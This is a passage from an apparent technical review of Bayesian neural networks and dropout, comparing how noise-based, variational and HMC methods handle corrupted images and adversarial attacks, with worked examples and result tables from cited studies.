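On CIFAR-100, raising $\gamma$ improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The best value was higher for more severe corruptions, but it reduced performance on clean images. An engineer who tuned $\gamma$ on clean validation data would therefore choose less noise than works best under severe corruption.

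This creates a tension with the Bayesian interpretation. In variational Gaussian dropout, the best noise variance was about $1/(2cN)$ for $N$ training examples, where $c$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to the noise. Leaving out the prior, the entropy reward multiplies this by $\gamma+1$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\gamma+1}{2cN}.$$

For a fixed $\gamma$, the noise shrinks as the training set size $N$ grows, but corruption such as dirt on a camera lens does not. To keep the same tolerance to corruption, $\gamma+1$ would have to grow in proportion to $N$, which would cancel posterior contraction.

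If anything, the improvement under corruption came from deliberately moving $q$ away from the posterior, so it is not evidence that $q$ approximates the posterior accurately. The same reasoning offers a defence of a fixed drop rate. Osband and colleagues rightly object that its spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate, but a network may need that persistent noise to tolerate damaged inputs.

Trinh and colleagues argue that the model was wrong because it assumed future images would resemble the training images, and they note that statisticians use flattened posteriors to protect against misspecified models. That is a reasonable motive for adding noise, but the right amount then depends on the corruptions one expects, and clean training data contain no information about those.

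In their main benchmark, Trinh and colleagues used 18-layer residual networks and averaged predictions over 30 draws of the noise. They compared these networks with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training; a method that samples weights; and ASAM, which looks for weights where the loss is flat. The noisy networks had the lowest NLL and error on corrupted CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-100 took 18,093 seconds, compared with 4,528 for SWAG, because each example needed four draws of the noise. MC dropout was not among the baselines, so the benchmark does not show how much a learned $q$ improves on ordinary masks.

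### Noise on every weight, and rank-1 factors

The same argument works without a posterior. In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) multiply every weight by independent Gaussian noise with mean 1 and a fixed variance during training. This is Gaussian dropout on individual weights with a fixed $\alpha$, but they present it as data augmentation and call it DAMP. Each training step splits the batch into parts and draws separate noise for each part, so training takes about as long as usual.

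They prove that for a bounded corruption $g$ there is a set of weight multipliers $\xi_g$ for which

$$\mathcal{L}(W;\, g(D)) \le \mathcal{L}(W\circ\xi_g;\, D) + \frac{C_g}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average training loss and $C_g$ is a positive constant. The loss on corrupted images is thus at most the loss on clean images with perturbed weights, plus a term that weight decay keeps small. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input does not change too abruptly.

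The theorem doesn't show that random noise will come close to $\xi_g$, and $C_g$ could be large. The link between random noise and real corruptions depends on the assumption that robustness to easily simulated changes carries over to others. Rusak and colleagues provided some support for this in 2020, when they found that training on images with Gaussian noise also helped with other types of corruption.

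DAMP trained a small vision transformer from scratch to a top-1 error of 23.7 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50, using only basic image preprocessing. Vision transformers usually need heavy data augmentation to reach that error. The paper also reports lower error on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. However, training returns a single set of weights, so there is no spread of predictions across weight draws to help a user spot an unfamiliar image.

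Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, keep the noise at test time but use far less of it. Each weight becomes

$$w'_{jk} = r_j\, w_{jk}\, s_k ,$$

where $r_j$ belongs to the unit that sends the signal and $s_k$ to the unit that receives it. The matrix of multipliers $r_j s_k$ has rank 1, hence the name. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 2,000 random factors. The weights $w_{jk}$ are point estimates. The factors have a prior, which makes the prior on $w'_{jk}$ a Gaussian scale mixture with two scales, and a variational posterior.

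That posterior is a mixture of several Gaussians, each of which can represent a different version of the network, much like the members of an ensemble. For a ResNet-50, a mixture of ten increases the parameter count by 0.4 per cent, while an ensemble of ten increases it by 900 per cent. Dusenberry and colleagues report better log-likelihood, accuracy and calibration than MC dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on both the ordinary and corrupted test sets.

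Some of their side experiments suggest where the gain comes from. Compared with putting a distribution on $r$ or $s$ alone, putting distributions on both made little difference on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but improved accuracy, NLL and ECE on corrupted ones. The random spread within each part of the mixture also mattered. Dusenberry and colleagues found worse NLL and ECE with BatchEnsemble, a related method that gives each member fixed factors with no noise. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree.

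They also compared two training objectives. One averages the likelihood over the parts of the mixture before taking the logarithm, which gives a tighter bound on $\log p(D)$. The other averages the log-likelihoods, which gives a looser bound. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the looser bound gave better predictions on test data, so following the Bayesian objective more closely again did not improve the results.

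### Keeping accuracy and admitting its loss

A network can achieve a low ECE on corrupted images by staying accurate, so that its usual confidence remains justified. It can also do so by becoming less confident as its accuracy falls, and only this second way is calibrated robustness.

| | Accuracy under blur | Confidence under blur | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| Network B | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

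Network A has the smaller gap, and most users would prefer it for this blur. But its confidence has not changed, so users would not notice a corruption that reduced its accuracy. Network B has lost 32 points of accuracy, but its confidence has also dropped by 22 points, so users can tell that something is wrong.

Trinh and colleagues' argument mainly predicts behaviour like network A's. Their calibration results are harder to interpret. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the noisy networks had a worse ECE than the baselines. As corruption increased, the baselines' ECE rose rapidly while the noisy networks' ECE stayed below a fixed level. The noisy networks' confidence may have fallen with their accuracy. But if a network is underconfident on clean images, its ECE can also fall when its confidence never changes, because its accuracy drops towards that confidence. Plotting average confidence against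 accuracy at each corruption level would distinguish the two explanations.

On ImageNet, by contrast, dropout's median ECE under corruption was less than half that of the plain network, but its Brier score was worse (0.754 against 0.733), as was its median NLL (3.05 against 2.91). The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so dropout probably improved the network's calibration but made it worse at telling cases apart. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the settings for ImageNet as they did for the other data, and a lower drop rate might have worsened these scores less.

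Object detection shows confidence and accuracy together more directly. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) extends Gal and Ghahramani's argument to stochastic depth, in which each test-time pass skips a random set of residual blocks. (Depth Uncertainty Networks instead average over depths in a single pass.) Müller et al. fine-tuned three detectors on COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and tested them on COCO-O, which shows similar objects in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table compares results on ordinary photographs and tattoos. Accuracy is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects.

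| Detector | Noise | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.064 | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.054 | 113% |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.499 | 0.156 | 22% |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.491 | 0.148 | 21% |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.449 | 0.137 | 33% |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.437 | 0.135 | 33% |

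Accuracy fell by more than two thirds in every row, but entropy rose strongly only in Faster R-CNN. In the other two detectors, stochastic depth was better calibrated than dropout on ordinary photographs, with an ECE of 0.035 against 0.060 on YOLOv8x. This brought no clear benefit under shift, where the two methods behaved almost identically.

Entropy also did not always rise when accuracy fell. For RT-DETRx with dropout, accuracy was 0.284 on handmade objects and 0.201 on sketches, yet entropy was 8 per cent lower on the sketches.

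Some of this may come from how Müller and colleagues measured entropy. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and averaging the entropies over all classes, most of which are clearly absent, can hide a large change in the entropy of one class. The detectors also discard low-confidence boxes before the entropy is measured, so an object that a detector misses entirely lowers its accuracy but adds no uncertainty. Müller and colleagues report ECE only for the ordinary photographs and did not test an ensemble.

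Language models can show the same failure. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a dropout rate of 0.1 in the adapters. On new questions from the same set, accuracy was 92.8 per cent and the ECE was 6.5 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, accuracy fell to 72.1 per cent and the ECE rose to 25.4 per cent. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 99 to about 97 per cent while its accuracy fell by 21 points.

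Xie and colleagues' remedy penalises the model for moving away from the predictions it made early in training, when it was better calibrated. With this penalty, and on the same assumption, confidence fell from about 94 to about 86 per cent while accuracy fell by 20 points. That is a clear improvement, but confidence still fell less than half as much as accuracy. They did not test MC dropout, so it is unknown whether averaging over the adapter's masks would have done as well.

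## Whether a more exact posterior would be more robust

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers of a realistic size and found that averaging over the exact posterior does not make a network cope best with blurred or noisy images. This contradicts an assumption behind many criticisms of MC dropout, that a better approximation to the posterior would give better predictions.

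### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples by simulating a particle that slides over a surface shaped by the posterior density. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior. The method is far too slow for everyday use. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips. The full run of 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for training the ordinary network.

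All methods trained on the same 40,960 images without data augmentation, and the Bayesian networks had independent Gaussian priors on their weights. The corrupted images are those of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all types and intensities. Agreement is the share of clean test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. (For HMC itself, it compares one run of the sampler with two others.)

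| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Cyclical stochastic gradient HMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |

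HMC was six points more accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, but it lost that whole advantage on corrupted ones and was less accurate than the ordinary network when the corruption was severe. Cyclical stochastic gradient HMC, a sampler that needs less compute, matched HMC's predictions most closely, yet it was less accurate on corrupted images than Langevin dynamics, which matched them less well. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

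HMC is the best reference available for a network of this size, but it may not have explored the whole posterior. Separate runs agreed closely on about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed. The comparison did not include MC dropout.

The HMC posterior was still useful for recognising unfamiliar images. HMC gave a random CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a random photograph of a house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. HMC was better calibrated than the ordinary network on some types of image corruption and worse on others.

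### A pixel that was always black

The follow-up paper *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the loss of accuracy. It opens with an extreme case, the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, in which people can still easily recognise the objects. HMC classified 44 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a MAP estimate of the same network.

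Suppose that pixel $k$ is black, with value zero, in every training image, as many pixels near the edge of MNIST digits are. Hidden unit $j$ in the first layer receives

$$a_j = b_j + \sum_i x_i w_{ij},$$

where $b_j$ is its bias. The term $x_k w_{kj}$ is zero whatever the weight, so the likelihood does not depend on $w_{kj}$. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

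$$p(W \mid D) = p(w_{kj})\; p(W_{\text{rest}} \mid D).$$

The weight's posterior is the same as its prior, and more images would not change that. A MAP estimate sets the weight to the point of highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Suppose that noise in a test image sets 100 such pixels to 1. The Gaussian prior in the paper's MNIST networks has a standard deviation of 0.1, so each of the 256 hidden units receives an extra random input with variance $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. These extra inputs are independent across hidden units, and the MAP network receives none of them.

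Averaging over many sampled networks would remove this noise from the mean prediction of a linear model, since positive and negative draws cancel, but it does not remove the noise after a ReLU. With noise of standard deviation 1, a unit whose input was exactly 0 outputs 0.40 on average instead of 0, and a unit at −1 outputs 0.08 instead of 0. The next layer then receives a pattern of activity that did not occur in training.

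Black pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose instead that two pixels are always equal in training. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is

$$x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)(w_1+w_2) + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)(w_1-w_2).$$

The second term is always zero in training, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and their difference keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels unequal makes the second term nonzero. Any other exact linear relation between the inputs also leaves a combination of the weights with its prior distribution. In convolutional layers, the relations that matter are those among the pixels within each small patch that a filter covers.

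Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which training images vary least lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy but hardly changed the MAP network's. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two networks were about equally robust. The explanation also predicts which corruptions do harm. Convolutional Bayesian networks handled sideways shifts well, which leave the relations within small patches of the image intact. Random pixel noise, which disrupts those relations, was among the most damaging corruptions.

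Very small training sets leave more directions undetermined, and the same problem then appears on clean test digits. With 50 training examples, HMC reached 53.4 per cent accuracy and the MAP estimate reached 66.4 per cent. With 1,000 examples, both reached about 90 per cent.

### Why dropout escapes this failure

Dropout with weight decay trains an approximate MAP estimate, so the weights attached to a pixel that is always black in training shrink towards zero. A dropout mask multiplies those weights by 0 or 1, so they stay at zero and MC dropout adds no noise when the pixel is no longer black at test time. Izmailov and colleagues argue this from how dropout works and do not test it.

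Avoiding this problem depends on weight decay or small initial weights. Without weight decay, a weight that never affects the loss has no gradient and stays at its initial value. Ordinary networks usually start with small weights, which is probably why those trained on MNIST without weight decay remained fairly robust. Larger initial weights made them worse on most corruptions.

Dropout is also unaffected by a new pixel that matters. If a camera is pointed at a control panel whose warning light was off in every training image, a network with zero weights on the light's pixels makes the same prediction, with the same confidence, when the light comes on. Networks sampled from the exact posterior would at least disagree somewhat. Training images can't show whether a newly lit pixel is dust or a warning, so the prior has to determine how the model treats it.

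A variational posterior with independent Gaussian weights can avoid this failure for a different reason. Suppose, in the example of the two equal pixels, that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and the data determine the sum of the weights to within about 0.01. The exact posterior gives the difference between the weights a standard deviation of 0.14. The best independent approximation gives 0.014, because it can be accurate about the sum only by making both weights narrow. This tenfold underestimate makes the predictions more robust when noise makes the pixels unequal. For black pixels, though, the approximation matches the prior and fails as the exact posterior does. A comparison of fully connected MNIST networks is consistent with these mixed results.

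| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Independent Gaussians | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Trinh and colleagues made networks more robust by flattening the posterior over multiplicative noise. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues instead sharpened the posterior over the weights, raising its density to the power 1,000, and closed the gap with ordinary training on noisy digits. These results are compatible because multiplicative noise is proportional to the weight, so increasing it perturbs the features the network uses but adds nothing to a weight of zero, whereas sampling from a Gaussian posterior adds noise to unused weights too. Sharpening reduces this noise, shrinking a prior standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.003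 in directions the data don't constrain. In the follow-up paper, however, sharpened posteriors helped with some kinds of image noise, did worse on bright and striped digits, and brought little improvement on average.

### A prior that follows the data

If the prior causes the damage, one can change it. Izmailov and colleagues propose EmpCov, a prior for the first layer that uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs. The incoming weights of each hidden unit have the prior

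$$w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; c\,\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $c$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 lit pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each hidden unit instead of 1. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

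EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy with a convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it made a small Bayesian network competitive with an ensemble of ten, though the Bayesian network did worse than the MAP estimate when the contrast changed.

EmpCov barely improved the MNIST network's accuracy on fog or extra brightness, which shift the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by $s$, the output of a convolutional filter changes by $s$ times the sum of its weights. A second prior, which pulls that sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but not on Gaussian noise.

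A prior based on input variance can also reduce accuracy. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct label in every training image but not in the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the EmpCov prior allowed them large weights, and a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent.

Laplace and Student-t priors have heavier tails than a Gaussian and belong to the same family of Gaussian scale mixtures as dropout's prior, but they still gave poor results under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. A spike-and-slab prior handles unused weights better. In the sparse network that Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues sampled, only 5 per cent of the weights on always-black pixels were nonzero. If the slab were as wide as the Gaussian prior it replaced, this would cut the variance of the added noise by a factor of 20. This may explain why that network tolerated noise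 better than the dense Bayesian one.

### Correcting the inputs instead

ShiftMatch leaves the prior and the posterior samples alone and changes the features at test time. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed it so that they could reuse the expensive HMC samples. At every layer, it gives a batch of test features the same mean and covariance as the training features:

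$$h' = (h - m_{\text{test}})\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + m_{\text{train}},$$

where $m$ is a mean and $C$ a covariance matrix. For a single feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the corrupted batch, a value of 8 becomes $(8-5)/3 + 2 = 3$. A pixel that was always black has a training mean and variance of zero, so it returns to zero.

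Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch also corrects later layers. In convolutional networks, it matches the covariance between positions in each channel, which lets it undo some blurs almost completely. Wang and Aitchison compared it with test-time batch normalisation, which matches only means and variances. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest intensity.

| Correction | Ordinary network | Ensemble of 50 | HMC |
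|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time batch normalisation | 8.2 | 10.6 | 21.9 |
| ShiftMatch | 13.1 | 12.4 | 24.6 |

ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy about twice as much as the ensemble's, but HMC had started lower. With the correction, the two had similar accuracy, even though HMC's samples had taken far more compute to produce. The uncorrected ensemble still had the best ECE of the methods compared, so the correction helped accuracy more than calibration.

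ShiftMatch also needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, which the other methods do not use. It can't estimate the covariance from a single image, and its gains were smaller when half of each batch was clean.

### The theoretical case against adversarial examples

Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith derived conditions in 2018 under which an idealised Bayesian network would have no adversarial examples. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues point out in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that it is unclear how to check these conditions, which require the network to be invariant under every symmetry of the data.

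Carbone and colleagues took a geometric approach in 2020, and the 2022 paper proves their conjecture. Suppose that all images lie in a subspace of the space of pixel values, and that a network fits every point of the subspace perfectly. Its loss can't change within the subspace, so an attack that follows the slope of the loss has to leave the subspace. Many networks fit the data equally well, but their losses slope in opposite directions outside the subspace, so averaging over the networks could cancel the slopes.

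The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors is a Gaussian process. For regression, the average prediction is a weighted sum of covariances with the training inputs:

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\, c(x, x_i).$$

In a fully connected network, the covariance function $c(x,x_i)$ depends only on the dot products $x\cdot x$, $x\cdot x_i$ and $x_i\cdot x_i$. Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to the subspace. As $x$ moves along $v$, $x\cdot x$ changes at the rate $2\,v\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x_i$ changes at the rate $v\cdot x_i$. Both rates are zero because $x$ and $x_i$ lie in the subspace. The average prediction therefore has zero slope along $v$, even if every sampled network has a steep one.

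The always-black pixel is an example of such a direction. Its random weights can make the slope of the average output zero and still ruin predictions on noisy images, because a zero slope only limits the effect of very small changes. Suppose a hidden unit receives an input of 0.5, and 100 black pixels light up to a tenth of full brightness. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the unit's average output after a ReLU is still 0.50. At full brightness, the standard deviation is 1 and the average output is 0.70.

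Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. Real networks have finite width, and photographs do not lie in a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training points influence a prediction most, but they do not prove it. The slope vanishes only on average over the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. It also vanishes only at points on the data subspace, so inputs already off the subspace lack this protection.

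Dropout is further from these conditions than the samplers are. Cancellation requires each network to have a counterpart with the opposite slope and equal probability. A Bernoulli mask can remove a weight but can't reverse its sign, so masking a single trained network doesn't generally produce these counterparts.

### What the evaluations found

Bortolussi and colleagues reported experiments in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind these and other claims of robustness and found errors that had weakened the attacks. For example, the code applied the softmax function twice, and very large logits caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero. After they corrected the errors, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits fell from a reported 97.0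 per cent to 2.2 per cent for an HMC network, and from 93.8 to 0.1 per cent for a variational network. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem.

They also trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction, using standard limits on how much each pixel could change. The table gives results for a small convolutional network.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
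|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| MC dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Every network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network had 4.2 per cent accuracy with MC dropout and 4.7 per cent without it. Bayesian and ordinary networks also did not differ significantly under smaller perturbations.

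Weak attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Another variational network in the study kept 41.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST under a single-step attack but only 0.6 per cent under a many-step attack. Arnstad and colleagues tested their shrinkage priors only with a single-step attack.

Even if a network misclassifies an adversarial image, its uncertainty might reveal the attack. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial images by dropout uncertainty in 2017, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated the method the same year. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that the epistemic uncertainty of MC dropout helped detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in that evaluation as well. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

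Their own detection test mixes clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejects the most uncertain predictions first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. If the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector scores 87.5 per cent, random rejection scores 50 per cent, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5 per cent. The last column of the table covers a network trained on digits and shown images of clothing that were altered to make it less uncertain about them. Before the alteration, all three methods scored about 84 per cent on these images.

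| Method | Attacked digits | Attacked clothing | Clothing shown to a digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60% | 41% | 47% |
| MC dropout | 27% | 29% | 20% |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 20% | 25% | 18% |

MC dropout scored well below 50 per cent in every column, so its uncertainty was usually higher on the images it classified correctly than on those it misclassified. This is the opposite of calibrated robustness. It scored 25 per cent on the digits even when the attack was designed only to cause errors, not to affect the uncertainty.

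HMC did better than the two approximations in all three columns, and somewhat better than random rejection on attacked digits. This is the only result in the study that clearly favours more exact inference, but it is modest, because HMC's accuracy on those digits was below 1 per cent and the study did not run HMC on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues note that the only empirical defence to have held up at standard perturbation sizes is adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples and does not require a posterior.

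### Better inference or a better prior

Whether better inference helps depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Foong and colleagues found that the exact posterior was suitably uncertain in the gap between two clusters of training data, while dropout was not, so a more exact method would improve predictions there. It would also improve accuracy on images similar to the training data, if the HMC results carry over to other networks.

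In directions where the training inputs never vary, more accurate inference only reproduces the prior more faithfully. An independent Gaussian prior implies that a pixel that never varies in training probably matters about as much as any other, which is a poor assumption for the edge of a photograph. With that prior, even a perfect sampler would be vulnerable to noise. The EmpCov prior changes this assumption and can recover much of the lost accuracy with the same method of inference.

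An engineer who uses dropout makes a similar choice when setting weight decay and the size of the initial weights, often without thinking of either as a prior. Small weights on unused inputs are sensible if new signals on those inputs are likely to be noise. If those signals might carry information, the engineer needs training examples that contain them or a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, because resampling the dropout masks will not reveal the problem.
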